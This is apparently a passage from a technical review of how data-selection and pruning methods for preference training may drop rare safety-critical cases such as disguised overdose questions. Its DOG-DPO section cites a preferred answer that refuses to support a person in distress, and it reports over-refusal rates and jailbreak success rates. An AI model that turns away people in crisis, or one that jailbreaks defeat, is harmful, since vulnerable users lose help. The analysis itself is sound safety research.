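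A toy dataset with one-number embeddings shows the order in which the shortcut picks examples. Twenty-one ordinary dosage questions lie at intervals of 0.2 from 0 to 4, with a disguised overdose question among them at 2.1. Three explicit crisis messages lie at 9, 9.2 and 9.4, and a page of random characters lies at 30. Starting from the question at 0, the shortcut adds the random characters, then the crisis message at 9.4, then the dosage questions at 4 and 2. It doesn't add a second crisis message until the largest remaining distance has shrunk to 0.4. It picks the disguised question last of the 26 examples, because that question is only 0.1 from the dosage question at 2.

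Sener and Savarese justify the rule with a bound for image classifiers. If every example is within a distance $\delta$ of a chosen one, the average loss on the full dataset exceeds the average loss on the subset by at most a constant times $\delta$, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the correct label changes only gradually between nearby examples. Headache and overdose questions break this assumption when the developer embeds only prompts. The bound also concerns average loss, so it can hold even if a model gets every disguised case wrong. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, also warn that covering the space evenly may not match the boundaries a model has to learn.

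### Determinant-based selection

The last rule treats each embedding as an arrow and prefers a set of arrows that spans a large volume. For two arrows of length 1 with cosine similarity $s$, the squared area between them is the determinant of their table of similarities:

$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

For two embeddings scaled to length 1, the determinant of their similarity matrix is 1 if they are at right angles. It is only 0.078 for the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), which have a similarity of 0.96. With three or more embeddings, the determinant also reflects redundancy that no single comparison would show. An embedding can differ from every chosen one and still lie in the plane that two of them span, which makes the determinant 0.

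The method picks one example from a small separate cluster early, but picks more only if the cluster's members point in different directions. It also tends to pick an isolated example early if that example points in a new direction. A disguised question in a crowded region is picked late. The developer can also favour some pairs, such as those of higher quality, by making their arrows longer, because longer arrows span more volume.

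A determinantal point process is the random version of this rule and is more likely to draw sets with larger determinants. According to *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025), researchers have used it to choose data for annotation, instruction tuning and pretraining. However, *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports only a slight improvement over random sampling when using a determinant rule to pick a reference set.

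### DOG-DPO

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that diversity selection can help safety. It pooled five datasets of preference pairs about safety, 259,000 pairs in total, and used a determinant rule to select either 10,000 or 30,000 of them for DPO.

They represented each pair by the difference between the embeddings of its two answers:

$$z_i = h(x_i, y_w) - h(x_i, y_l)$$

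Here $h$ is the language model's own embedding of the prompt and answer together. Zhang and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, $z_i$ gives the direction in which a pair pushes the model during DPO, so two pairs with parallel differences have nearly the same effect on it. This should help with disguised cases, since a headache pair and an overdose pair can have very different directions even if their prompts are almost identical.

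The next step measures each difference along a limited number of directions. Fifty of these capture most of the variation in the largest dataset, and Zhang and colleagues added others for variation in the smaller datasets that those fifty miss. The squared measurements form a list $\phi_i$, and its length $q_i$ serves as a score for the strength of the pair. The selection rule then looks for the set $S$ of $K$ pairs that maximizes a log-determinant:

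$$\log \det (L_S + \varepsilon I), \qquad L_{ij} = q_i \, q_j \exp\!\left( - \frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2}{2\tau^2} \right)$$

The width $\tau$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $\varepsilon I$ is a tiny correction that keeps the calculation stable. If we ignore that correction, the determinant for two pairs is $q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - k^2)$, where $k$ is the exponential term. The rule therefore favours strong pairs that differ from each other. It adds one pair at a time, giving 90% of the weight to the gain in the log-determinant and 10% to $q_i$ alone.

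To measure robustness, Zhang and colleagues attacked the trained models with harmful prompts from four benchmarks and subtracted the average attack success rate from 1.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, 10,000 pairs | Llama-3.2-3B, 30,000 pairs | Gemma-3-1B, 10,000 pairs | Gemma-3-1B, 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | .810 | .811 | .679 | .692 |
| k-means | .907 | .898 | .713 | .749 |
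| DOG-DPO without the diversity term | .908 | .961 | .727 | .769 |
| DOG-DPO | .956 | .966 | .765 | .773 |
| All 259,000 pairs | .977 | .977 | .744 | .744 |

When the Llama model was trained on 10,000 pairs, attacks succeeded about 4% of the time if DOG-DPO selected the pairs, compared with 9% for k-means and 19% for random selection. Training on the full data lowered the rate to about 2%. On the Gemma model, DOG-DPO did better than the full data. With 30,000 pairs, the Llama model refused 15.7% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 16.3% after training on all the data, so extra refusals don't explain the gains.

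The version without the diversity term ranks pairs by strength and ignores how much they overlap. With 10,000 pairs, the diversity term adds 4.8 percentage points of robustness on Llama and 3.8 on Gemma, but with 30,000 it adds less than half a point on either model. Zhang and colleagues attribute differences of up to 1.5 points in another test to random variation between runs, so the gain with 30,000 pairs may not be real. Diversity probably matters most when the subset is small.

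The effect was larger in a second test. When Zhang and colleagues chose the subset by $q_i$ alone, attacks from the WildJailbreak benchmark succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% under the usual setting. The success rate of AutoDAN, which searches automatically for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, rose from 2.9% to 21.4%. The benefit of diversity evidently depends on which selection rule it replaces.

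### Limits of the evidence from DOG-DPO

Every pair in the pool came from a safety dataset, so a pair about self-harm competed for places with pairs about fraud and kidnapping, not with thousands of formatting questions. In a general preference dataset, the directions with the most variation might reflect length or style, and a rare danger might not have a direction of its own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that chosen and rejected answers usually differ sharply in safety data, and that nobody has systematically tested the method in other domains.

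The main scores are averages over whole benchmarks. The appendices cover over-refusal, general knowledge and running time, but don't break down attack success or retention rates by harm category. One of the benchmarks, JailbreakBench, has only 100 prompts in ten categories, so even a breakdown would rest on very few prompts per category. None of the four benchmarks tests how a model replies to a user in crisis. The training pool included some relevant pairs, 5,721 (2.2%) from the hate and self-harm subsets of the Safer-Instruct dataset, but the paper doesn't report how many of them the filter kept.

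DOG-DPO also deliberately gives less influence to atypical examples. It multiplies a pair's measurements along the directions added for the smaller datasets by a "typicality" weight:

$$w_i = \exp\!\left( -\tfrac{1}{2} D_i^2 \right)$$

$D_i$ is the pair's distance from the average of its source dataset, scaled by how much that dataset varies in each direction. At a distance of 1 the weight is 0.61, and at 3 it is 0.01. The average of $D_i^2$ equals the number of directions, so with a dozen directions a pair at a typical distance gets a weight of about 0.002. Zhang and colleagues note that the weight pushes most pairs towards 0, which suggests that the selection depended mainly on the fifty directions from the largest dataset. The weight doesn't apply to those fifty directions, so an atypical pair can still be selected if it has a large value along one of them.

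The weight compares a pair only with others from the same source, so storing crisis conversations as a separate dataset would help protect them. If they were scattered through a large general dataset, they would look atypical.

Another problem is that squaring the measurements discards their sign. For example, an overdose pair might prefer the crisis reply over a reply that just states a dose, while a headache pair has the opposite preference. The differences between preferred and rejected replies point in nearly opposite directions in the two pairs, but their squared measurements along the fifty main directions are nearly the same. The rule would then treat the pairs as redundant, although together they teach a model when each reply is right.

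The method may select a pair that covers a dangerous situation but teaches a bad response. Zhang and colleagues label one direction as redirecting users to psychological support. Their example is a prompt from someone whose thinking has become chaotic. The rejected answer suggests gambling and extreme sports, while the preferred answer begins by refusing to offer advice or support for "negative and dangerous behavior". A model that learned from this pair might turn away a person in distress, and a selection rule that measures only direction and strength can't detect this problem.

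### What diversity adds to other scores

*Data-DPO*, a similarly named method by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), shows more clearly what a diversity term adds to general selection. Despite its name, it chooses ordinary fine-tuning examples about images, each with one answer. It scores each example by adding three numbers: a prediction of how readily the model will learn from it, another model's quality rating, and a diversity score. The diversity score is 1 minus the example's similarity to the closest one already chosen.

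Sun and colleagues selected 10% of a dataset of about 186,000 examples using every combination of these numbers. They reported the average benchmark score, scaled so that training on the full dataset scores 100.

| Other scores used | Without diversity | With diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 (random choice) | 95.12 |
| Learning prediction | 92.33 | 99.26 |
| Quality | 98.96 | 100.21 |
| Learning prediction and quality | 93.25 | 102.63 |

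Selecting for diversity alone did no better than random choice, but diversity improved every combination that included another score. Selecting by the learning prediction alone did worse than random choice. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the selected examples being easy and coming from a narrow region. A diversity term prevents this by lowering the score of each further example from the same region. In DOG-DPO, selecting by strength alone also did badly.

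None of the benchmarks in this experiment tests safety. The diversity score uses embeddings of the input without the answer. If the same rule were applied to preference data, an overdose question disguised as a headache question would add almost nothing to the score once a headache question had already been selected.

### Telling rare cases from noise

Rules that favour isolated examples also select garbage, such as the page of random characters in the k-centre example. If a dataset has 500 garbled isolated examples and 25 that show a rare danger, deleting all 525 removes 20 bad examples for every useful one and would probably raise average scores. Designers therefore have a good reason to suppress outliers.

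Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight ways of choosing which questions about images to label, including k-centre selection, and none consistently beat random choice. Most of the methods they examined tended to select outliers, which were groups of questions that the models couldn't learn, such as those that required reading words in a picture. The methods worked better when these questions were removed from the pool. But whether a question is learnable depends on the model. Later models can read text in pictures, so a developer who had permanently deleted those questions would have lost useful data.

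Sener and Savarese saw sensitivity to outliers as a weakness of their rule. The version they recommend is allowed to leave up to 0.01% of the examples uncovered. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is ten examples, which could include every instance of a very rare emergency.

*MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in selecting data for instruction tuning. Its method records which groups of neurons respond strongly to each instruction and treats each group as a pattern. It deletes the rare patterns as probable noise, then keeps the most complex instruction for each remaining pattern. For a dataset of 52,002 instructions, the basic cut-off was 17 occurrences, and it was higher in some layers of the network. If signs of suicidal thoughts were as common in that dataset as in ChatGPT messages (0.05%), about 26 instructions would contain them. A pattern that appeared in only half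 of those would fall below the cut-off, so the method would not keep an instruction for it, although it could still keep some of those instructions for other patterns.

Bai and colleagues report an ablation to support deleting the rare patterns. With the deletion, a model trained on the selected data scored 5.10% higher on average than one trained on the full dataset, and without the deletion the gain was only 0.40%. But the deletion also shrank the selected set from 82% of the data to 15%, so the comparison can't show whether the rare patterns themselves did any harm.

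Jung, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TailedCore*, measured the conflict directly on photographs of manufactured products. Their system learns what normal products look like from a collection that has very few photographs of some products and includes some photographs of common products with defects. A rule that repeatedly picks the most different image patches favoured both rare products and defects. Removing the 15% of patches with the highest outlier scores deleted defects, but also most patches from rare products.

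Other signals may also fail to separate rare examples from mislabelled ones. According to *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023), one group of researchers found that mislabelled images in rare classes often have a higher loss, while another found that loss can't distinguish them from correctly labelled ones. To test a signal fairly, researchers need to know which examples are rare and which are mislabelled. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021), researchers built such a dataset from images by making 20% of the examples atypical and mislabelling another 20%. A similar test for preference data could mix genuine crisis pairs with pairs whose labels the researchers had swapped.

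A wrong label does not necessarily make a preference pair an outlier. If someone marks the wrong answer as better, the embeddings of the prompt and both answers stay the same. An outlier filter that uses those embeddings can therefore delete a pair about an unusual emergency while missing thousands of ordinary pairs with swapped labels. Swapping the labels does reverse the direction of DOG-DPO's difference vector, but squaring removes most of that information.

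Jung and colleagues solved their version of the problem with two representations. A scratch changes one patch of a photograph a lot but barely affects the embedding of the whole image, so a scratched screw still looks like one of many screws. They used whole-image embeddings to estimate how many photographs each product had, set aside the rare products, removed outliers from the rest, and then combined the two sets.

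A developer could similarly use descriptions of conversations to find rare emergencies and set them aside before filtering out noise. But Jung and colleagues assumed that the photographs of rare products had no defects. Crisis pairs can have wrong labels, so people would still have to check the ones set aside.

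## Quality, difficulty and agreement scores

Developers seldom choose training pairs by diversity alone. The other scores they mainly use are judged quality, difficulty, the gap in reward between the two answers, and agreement among judges. Llama 3's developers used quality and difficulty scores to choose which near-copy to keep during deduplication. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, diversity helped only when combined with another score. Most papers on these scores report average benchmark results, so the scores' effect on crisis pairs mostly has to be inferred.

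### Judged quality

A quality score often comes from a language model that grades each prompt. For UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues had a Llama model grade the clarity, specificity and structure of each prompt, from "very poor" to "excellent", and at first kept only "good" and "excellent" ones. A separate reward model scored the answers, and in four of the five source datasets, the chosen answer also had to score above the bottom quarter.

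People in crisis often write vague, unstructured messages, such as "took them all dont know what to do". A quality filter would probably drop these but keep a polished conversation that a specialist wrote for training. The prompt quality grades give this guess some support. In HelpSteer, which draws mainly on ChatGPT conversations that users shared, 35% of the prompts were graded "average" or worse. In each of the other four datasets, more than 75% were graded "good" or "excellent".

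The rule about answers adds to the risk. In most of the datasets, chosen answers to better-written prompts received higher rewards, so a badly written crisis message that passed the first rule would be more likely to fail the second. The cut-off also applies across all subjects in a dataset, so a short reply asking whether the user is safe might score below a long explanation of photosynthesis, although the two are not substitutes.

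UltraMix's last step provides direct evidence that its first quality rule removed useful pairs. In that step, Djuhera and colleagues relaxed the rule to allow "average" prompts and readmitted 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs. The average score rose from 55.4 to 56.0 on Llama and from 61.6 to 62.1 on Qwen. Both models did worse when trained on data filtered by prompt quality alone than when trained on TuluDPO.

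### Why UltraMix ignored its safety labels

Djuhera and colleagues left safety out of their recipe because in an earlier study they had found no significant correlation between safety labels and performance after training. That study used ordinary fine-tuning data, in which each prompt has one answer.

None of UltraMix's 14 benchmarks, which range from MMLU for knowledge to HumanEval for code, measures how often a model helps with dangerous requests. TruthfulQA comes closest, but it tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A model could stop refusing harmful requests without any of its benchmark scores falling, so a weak correlation between safety labels and these scores is little evidence of whether the labels matter for safety.

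The labels also mark only 2–5% of each dataset as unsafe. If that range holds for TuluDPO's 273,000 pairs, about 5,000 to 14,000 of them were labeled unsafe. Keeping track of those pairs would have taken little extra work, since the labels already existed. It would not have protected dangerous cases that look safe, such as a disguised overdose question.

### Difficulty and the Llama 3 coding filter

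UltraMix's difficulty label describes how much thought a prompt requires, and the recipe drops only "very easy" prompts. A one-line message from a suicidal user requires no expertise, so it might get the "very easy" label and be dropped, even though a bad answer could be fatal.

Other measures depend on how well a model handles the pair. One is validation loss, the loss on a pair that the model has not trained on. For DPO this is close to 0 when the model strongly favours the chosen answer and about 2.1 at a margin of −2, where it favours the rejected one. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had the model answer each prompt before preference training and compared its answer $\hat{y}$ with the two in the pair:

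$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_w}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_l})$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of an answer, and a low $m$ means the pair is hard. If the model answers a disguised overdose question with a dose, its answer resembles the rejected reply and $m$ is negative. A filter that removed hard pairs would therefore remove cases the model gets wrong. Kumar and colleagues used the score only to order pairs.

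Meta had a related problem in 2024 while preparing code data to fine-tune Llama 3. Earlier versions of the model gave each coding answer one point for correctness and one for style, and the team kept only answers with both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. The team then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until the answers passed, and performance recovered.

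That filter evaluated answers, but it also removed the prompt for each answer it rejected. A crisis prompt could be lost in the same way if its chosen reply were clumsy, and a specialist could prevent this by rewriting the reply.

### The gap between two answers

A reward gap measures how much better the chosen answer looks than the rejected one. It can come from a separate reward model or from the changes that DPO made to a language model:

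$$m_{\text{ext}} = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l), \qquad m_{\text{imp}} = h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)$$

The first is the external gap and the second the implicit gap, where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss.

The mildest rule keeps every pair with a positive gap. In four of the five datasets behind UltraMix, 20–30% of the labels conflicted with the reward model's scores. Djuhera and colleagues removed such pairs from each of the five datasets, and the average score rose in every case, on both Llama and Qwen. This is good evidence that many of the discarded labels were wrong or close to arbitrary.

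A stricter rule keeps only the pairs with the largest gaps. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, training on the top 40% lowered the average by 1.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen, while the positive-gap rule raised it by 0.7 and 0.4. Some of the loss may come from training on fewer pairs.

The largest-gap rule probably also removes pairs whose answers differ in one vital detail. For example, two long replies to someone who has swallowed too many tablets might be identical except for one sentence. The chosen reply tells the user to go to hospital now, even if they feel well, and the rejected reply tells them to go if they start to feel ill. Because the rest of the text is the same, a reward model may give both replies almost the same score. Usually a small gap means a trivial difference. In the code dataset, Djuhera and colleagues found small gaps where the chosen answer only added comments to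 code that worked the same way.

In an invented example with four pairs, the largest-gap rule keeps pairs with gaps above 3, the positive-gap rule keeps those with gaps above 0, and the smallest-gap rule keeps those with gaps below 1.

| Pair | Gap | Largest gaps | Positive gaps | Smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit crisis | 5 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Replies that differ in one vital sentence | 0.5 | Drop | Keep | Keep |
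| Disguised overdose that the reward model misses | −3 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| Headache question with swapped labels | −3 | Drop | Drop | Keep |

The last two pairs have the same gap, so no threshold can separate a danger that the reward model misses from a labelling mistake.

### The dispute over easy and hard pairs

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pairs with small or large reward gaps. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* argues for the smallest. A pair's influence in DPO shrinks as its gap grows, so a model should learn more from pairs it only just ranks correctly than from those it ranks correctly by a wide gap. The method measures implicit reward gaps with a model already trained on preferences, then uses the hardest 10% of pairs to train a different model. Across four datasets, it beat five other selection methods, and it beat training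 on all the data in more than 67.5% of comparisons.

The method ranks pairs by the signed value of their gaps, starting with the most negative. If the model that measures the gaps disagreed with the labels as often as UltraMix's reward model did, the selected 10% would consist entirely of pairs in which it scored the rejected response above the chosen one. These could include a disguised overdose pair, along with any number of pairs that really are mislabelled.

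Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, make the case for large gaps. They assume that a label depends on the true gap plus a random error:

$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) + \zeta$$

The error $\zeta$ can easily reverse the preference when the true gap is small, but rarely when it is large. It also shrinks the model's learned parameters towards zero, and choosing pairs with large gaps counteracts this. Training on 10% of the UltraFeedback dataset, selected this way, scored 3–8 percentage points higher than training on the full dataset on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also found that hard pairs, meaning those with high validation loss, are harmful. Training on them lowered the win rate by 9.4% in tests with four models on UltraFeedback.

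In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from other factors. They used a reward model as an oracle, treating its scores as correct. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially for smaller models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy.

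Part of the dispute comes from how researchers measure difficulty. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit and external gaps. Some pairs with large positive implicit gaps had strongly negative external gaps, so a pair can be easy by one measure and hard by the other.

For average performance, the evidence leans towards choosing easy pairs, particularly when labels are unreliable. It is weaker as a reason to drop pairs in which the danger is disguised. An oracle would recognise the danger in the overdose case and give the pair a large gap, so it would count as easy. An ordinary reward model that missed the warning would give it a small gap, so it would count as hard. Random noise might affect only some overdose pairs, but a blind spot would lower the scores of all of them.

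Developers can also keep hard pairs and introduce them later. Kumar and colleagues trained in three stages from easy to hard, and updated DPO's reference model after each stage. Averaged over three models and three safety benchmarks, the harmful response rate was 9.9%, compared with 23.5% for standard DPO on the same dataset. Because both the order and the reference model updates changed, the gain can't be attributed to the hard pairs alone, but including them didn't prevent it. They had also cleaned the labels before training, which left fewer mistakes among the hard pairs.

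### Agreement among judges

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can require several to agree. Deng and colleagues turn the gap from each source $i$ into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, then combine the probabilities as if the sources were independent:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1 - p_i)}$$

Two sources at 0.9 give a combined probability of 0.99, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.5. The method then keeps the pairs with the highest combined probabilities, so it can discard a correctly labelled crisis pair because a single source missed a warning sign.

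Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, use a stricter filter called DMAPO. It works on single answers instead of pairs:

1. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters writes four answers to each of 13,559 prompts, which gives 54,236 answers.
2. Three copies of a Qwen model rate each answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness.
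3. A fourth copy looks for flaws and subtracts up to 0.15 from all three ratings.
4. The filter marks an answer as desirable if every rating is at least 7 and as undesirable if every rating is at most 4. In both cases the variance of the ratings must be below 2.5. It discards everything else.

Only 1,871 answers (3.45%) passed, 951 of them desirable and 920 undesirable. Yao and colleagues trained on them with KTO, a method that learns from individual answers marked good or bad. The same answers yielded 742 pairs for methods that need pairs.

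The average rating was about 5.5 on each scale, so the filter mostly selects extreme ratings. If the ratings are whole numbers, an answer that meets the other conditions can exceed the variance limit only with ratings such as 7, 7 and 10. This is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' report that dropping the limit more than doubled the set, to about 4,300 answers.

Such a filter is likely to handle borderline requests worst. When someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a cautious answer might get a 5 for helpfulness and an 8 for accuracy, and the filter would discard it. The result could be worse for a disguised overdose question. If the judges miss the risk, they might give 9, 10 and 10 to an answer that states only a dose, and that answer would enter the training data as desirable. The judges are copies of one model with different instructions, so they probably share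 blind spots. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that judges can share biases and that passing the filter doesn't establish that an answer is safe.

Yao and colleagues ran no safety benchmark. After training on the selected answers, the Mistral model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 7.41 to 7.50 out of 10, which hid a fall in its mathematics score from 6.45 to 5.70. They suggest two possible causes: the conciseness judge may penalize long derivations, and the filter may have removed mathematical prompts that were already scarce. Other training methods also lowered the mathematics score, so the filter may not be the cause.

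The judge model and its instructions also affect which answers are selected. Changing either one produced a set that overlapped with the original by only 71–85%, while MT-Bench scores stayed between 7.45 and 7.48. A rare case could therefore enter or leave the data without visibly changing the scores.

### Rare cases inside covered clusters

Yao and colleagues checked whether their filter had narrowed the range of topics. They sorted the answers into 200 clusters by meaning. The selected set covered 184 clusters and a random set of the same size covered 187, so the filter evidently didn't restrict the selection to a few topics.

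A cluster counts as covered if a single answer from it survives. For example, a medication cluster might contain 400 answers, eight of them to disguised overdose questions. If 3.45% of answers survive at random, the chance of losing the whole cluster is less than one in a million. The chance of losing all eight overdose answers is

$$(1 - 0.0345)^8 \approx 0.76$$

The cluster would almost certainly count as covered, but three times out of four it would contain none of the dangerous cases. With DMAPO the odds could be better or worse, because whether those cases are kept depends on the ratings.

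The 16 clusters that DMAPO missed could include one of explicit crisis messages, but the paper doesn't list their subjects. If all 200 clusters were the same size, each would hold about 271 answers, and a random set would almost never miss one. The random set missed 13, so some clusters must be much smaller, probably including the 16 that DMAPO missed.

### Cleaning the labels in PiKacHHU

Without filtering, some preference data would train the wrong behavior into a model. Kumar and colleagues found this when they combined PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF into a safety dataset called PiKacHHU. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify every answer as safe or unsafe, and kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

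| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen answer unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected answer safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 | 3,969 |

Most of these labels weren't careless mistakes. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two answers, though both can be harmful, and in HH-RLHF, "rejected" often means less helpful. In one pair, a user asks for a senator's home address and the rejected answer declines to give it, so a model trained on that pair would learn to comply.

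A comparison with a larger dataset supports the cleaning. Kumar and colleagues also built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, which they judged noisier even after filtering. A Llama model trained on those pairs with standard DPO gave harmful responses to 72% of test prompts, compared with 22% when trained on PiKacHHU's 10,931 pairs. The rates for a Qwen model were 59% and 38%. The datasets differ in other ways, since the BeaverTails pairs cover only 4,617 prompts, but having more pairs didn't make up for their defects.

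Bad labels can also distort later filters. Djuhera and colleagues checked preferences with a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF. If that model learned to favour compliance, the positive-gap rule could discard correct pairs in which the chosen answer is a refusal.

PiKacHHU's own rule drops pairs in which both answers are safe, which can remove useful crisis data. It would drop a pair in which a suicidal user gets a caring reply and a curt refusal. It would probably drop the overdose pair too, because the ordinary dose looks safe. The remaining pairs teach a model to avoid unsafe answers, but not to choose the better of two safe ones. Kumar and colleagues also used only single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF, so that source could not supply cases in which the warning sign comes several messages earlier.

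The judge also makes mistakes. Kumar and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 200 model responses, half of which the judge had called safe. The judge agreed with the annotators on 93% of the responses, but 13 of the 14 disagreements were responses it had called safe and the annotators considered unsafe. Its error rate on PiKacHHU may be different, but some of the dataset's chosen answers are probably unsafe.

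## Pruning experiments that measured the worst-served class

Image classification gives the clearest measurements of which examples a model handles worse after filtering, because every picture has a label such as "cat" or "motorcycle". Researchers can delete part of the training data, train a classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on each class. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest of these accuracies. A classifier that gets 80% right on each of 99 classes and 0% on the last one has an average accuracy of 79.2% but a worst-class accuracy of 0%.

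Some classes do badly even without pruning. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has 500 small training photographs in each of 100 classes. The classifiers recognised 95% of motorcycles but only 51% of boys. Repeating existing images of the hard classes barely narrowed such gaps, while adding synthetic images narrowed them somewhat.

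### The methods that DRoP compared

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DRoP*, made the first systematic comparison of how pruning methods affect individual classes. They used CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), and trained a network from scratch on what each method kept:

- EL2N keeps images for which a briefly trained model's predictions are farthest from the correct label.
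- GraNd keeps images with the largest gradients, which push hardest on the model's parameters.
- Forgetting keeps images that a model most often learns and then gets wrong again.
- Dynamic Uncertainty keeps images for which the probability of the correct class fluctuates most during training.
- CoreSet is the k-centre shortcut, applied to a trained model's embeddings.
- Random pruning ignores the images' content.

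All the pruning methods tested, including k-centre selection, performed poorly on the weakest classes, although several did very slightly better than training on the full dataset. Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it did very badly on the worst class. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely.

At such low retention rates, Dynamic Uncertainty pruned hard classes more heavily than easy ones. A likely reason is that a model may never learn some images in a hard class. The probability of the correct label then stays near zero throughout training, and Dynamic Uncertainty rates an image as uninformative when that probability doesn't fluctuate. Average accuracy can hide the effect on hard classes, because complete failure on three classes out of 100 lowers it by at most three percentage points.

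### A model with two classes

Vysogorets and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show how the mix of classes affects the weaker one. Each example is a single number. Examples of the easy class follow a bell curve centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and examples of the hard class follow one centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier chooses a threshold $t$ and assigns everything above it to the hard class. The error rates are

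$$R_{\text{easy}}(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1 - t}{0.5}\right), \qquad R_{\text{hard}}(t) = \Phi(t - 1)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

If the classes are equally common, the threshold with the lowest average error is about −0.17. At that threshold, the classifier misclassifies 4.8% of easy examples and 12.1% of hard ones, an average of about 8.5%.

The best threshold for the worse-served class makes the two error rates equal, since moving it in either direction raises one of them. Setting $(-1 - t)/0.5 = t - 1$ gives $t = -1/3$, where both error rates are 9.1%. The hard class's error falls by three percentage points, and the average error rises by less than one.

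Ordinary training minimizes average error, so it leads to a threshold of −1/3 only if the mix of classes makes average error lowest there. Suppose the easy class has share $\phi_0$ and density $f_0$, and the hard class has share $\phi_1$ and density $f_1$. Moving the threshold $t$ slightly to the right corrects mistakes on easy examples at a rate of $\phi_0 f_0(t)$ and adds mistakes on hard ones at a rate of $\phi_1 f_1(t)$. These rates are equal at the threshold that minimizes average error.

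The point −1/3 lies 4/3 standard deviations from both centres. The two bell curves therefore have the same exponential factor there, and their heights differ only by the factor $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation:

$$\frac{\phi_0}{\phi_1} = \frac{f_1(-1/3)}{f_0(-1/3)} = \frac{1/1}{1/0.5} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The dataset needs one easy example for every two hard ones. A developer who starts with 1,000 of each and wants to keep half should keep about 333 easy and 667 hard examples, chosen at random within each class.

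### Why random removal within classes works

A filter can leave nearly the right proportions and still not help the hard class. Vysogorets and colleagues show this with a version of self-supervised pruning, which deletes the examples closest to the centre of their class because they are the most typical. In the two-class model, deleting everything within 0.46 of a centre removes about half the data, leaving about 358 of the 1,000 easy examples and 646 of the 1,000 hard ones. More of the hard examples survive because the easy class is packed more tightly around its centre.

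The best threshold on average is still −0.17, because the deleted points all lie between −1.46 and −0.54 or between 0.54 and 1.46. Every example near the threshold remains, so moving it a little changes the number of mistakes exactly as it did before.

If the developer instead keeps 358 easy and 646 hard examples at random, the best threshold moves to about −0.31, and the error rates become 8.3% and 9.5%. Random removal also thins out the easy examples near the threshold, so they have less influence on its position.

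Real image classes have no known standard deviation, so DRoP uses error rates instead. It trains a preliminary model on all the data and measures each class's accuracy $r_k$ on images held out from training. To keep a fraction $d$ of the dataset, it keeps this fraction of class $k$:

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1 - r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N} (1 - r_k)$$

Here $N_k$ is the size of the class and $N$ is the size of the dataset. For example, if two classes of 1,000 images each have error rates of 5% and 20%, and the developer keeps 40% of the data, DRoP randomly selects 160 images from the first class and 640 from the second. If the formula assigns a class more images than it has, DRoP keeps them all and divides the remaining places among the other classes.

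The following results are for datasets cut in half. Each shows average accuracy before the slash and worst-class accuracy after it, both in per cent. "With DRoP quotas" means that DRoP set the number of images per class and the named method chose which ones.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 92.8 / 84.8 | 70.0 / 35.8 | 61.6 / 17.8 |
| Random | 89.6 / 80.1 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 53.6 / 10.0 |
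| Random with DRoP quotas | 89.5 / 85.9 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 51.3 / 20.0 |
| GraNd | 91.9 / 83.6 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 48.7 / 12.4 |
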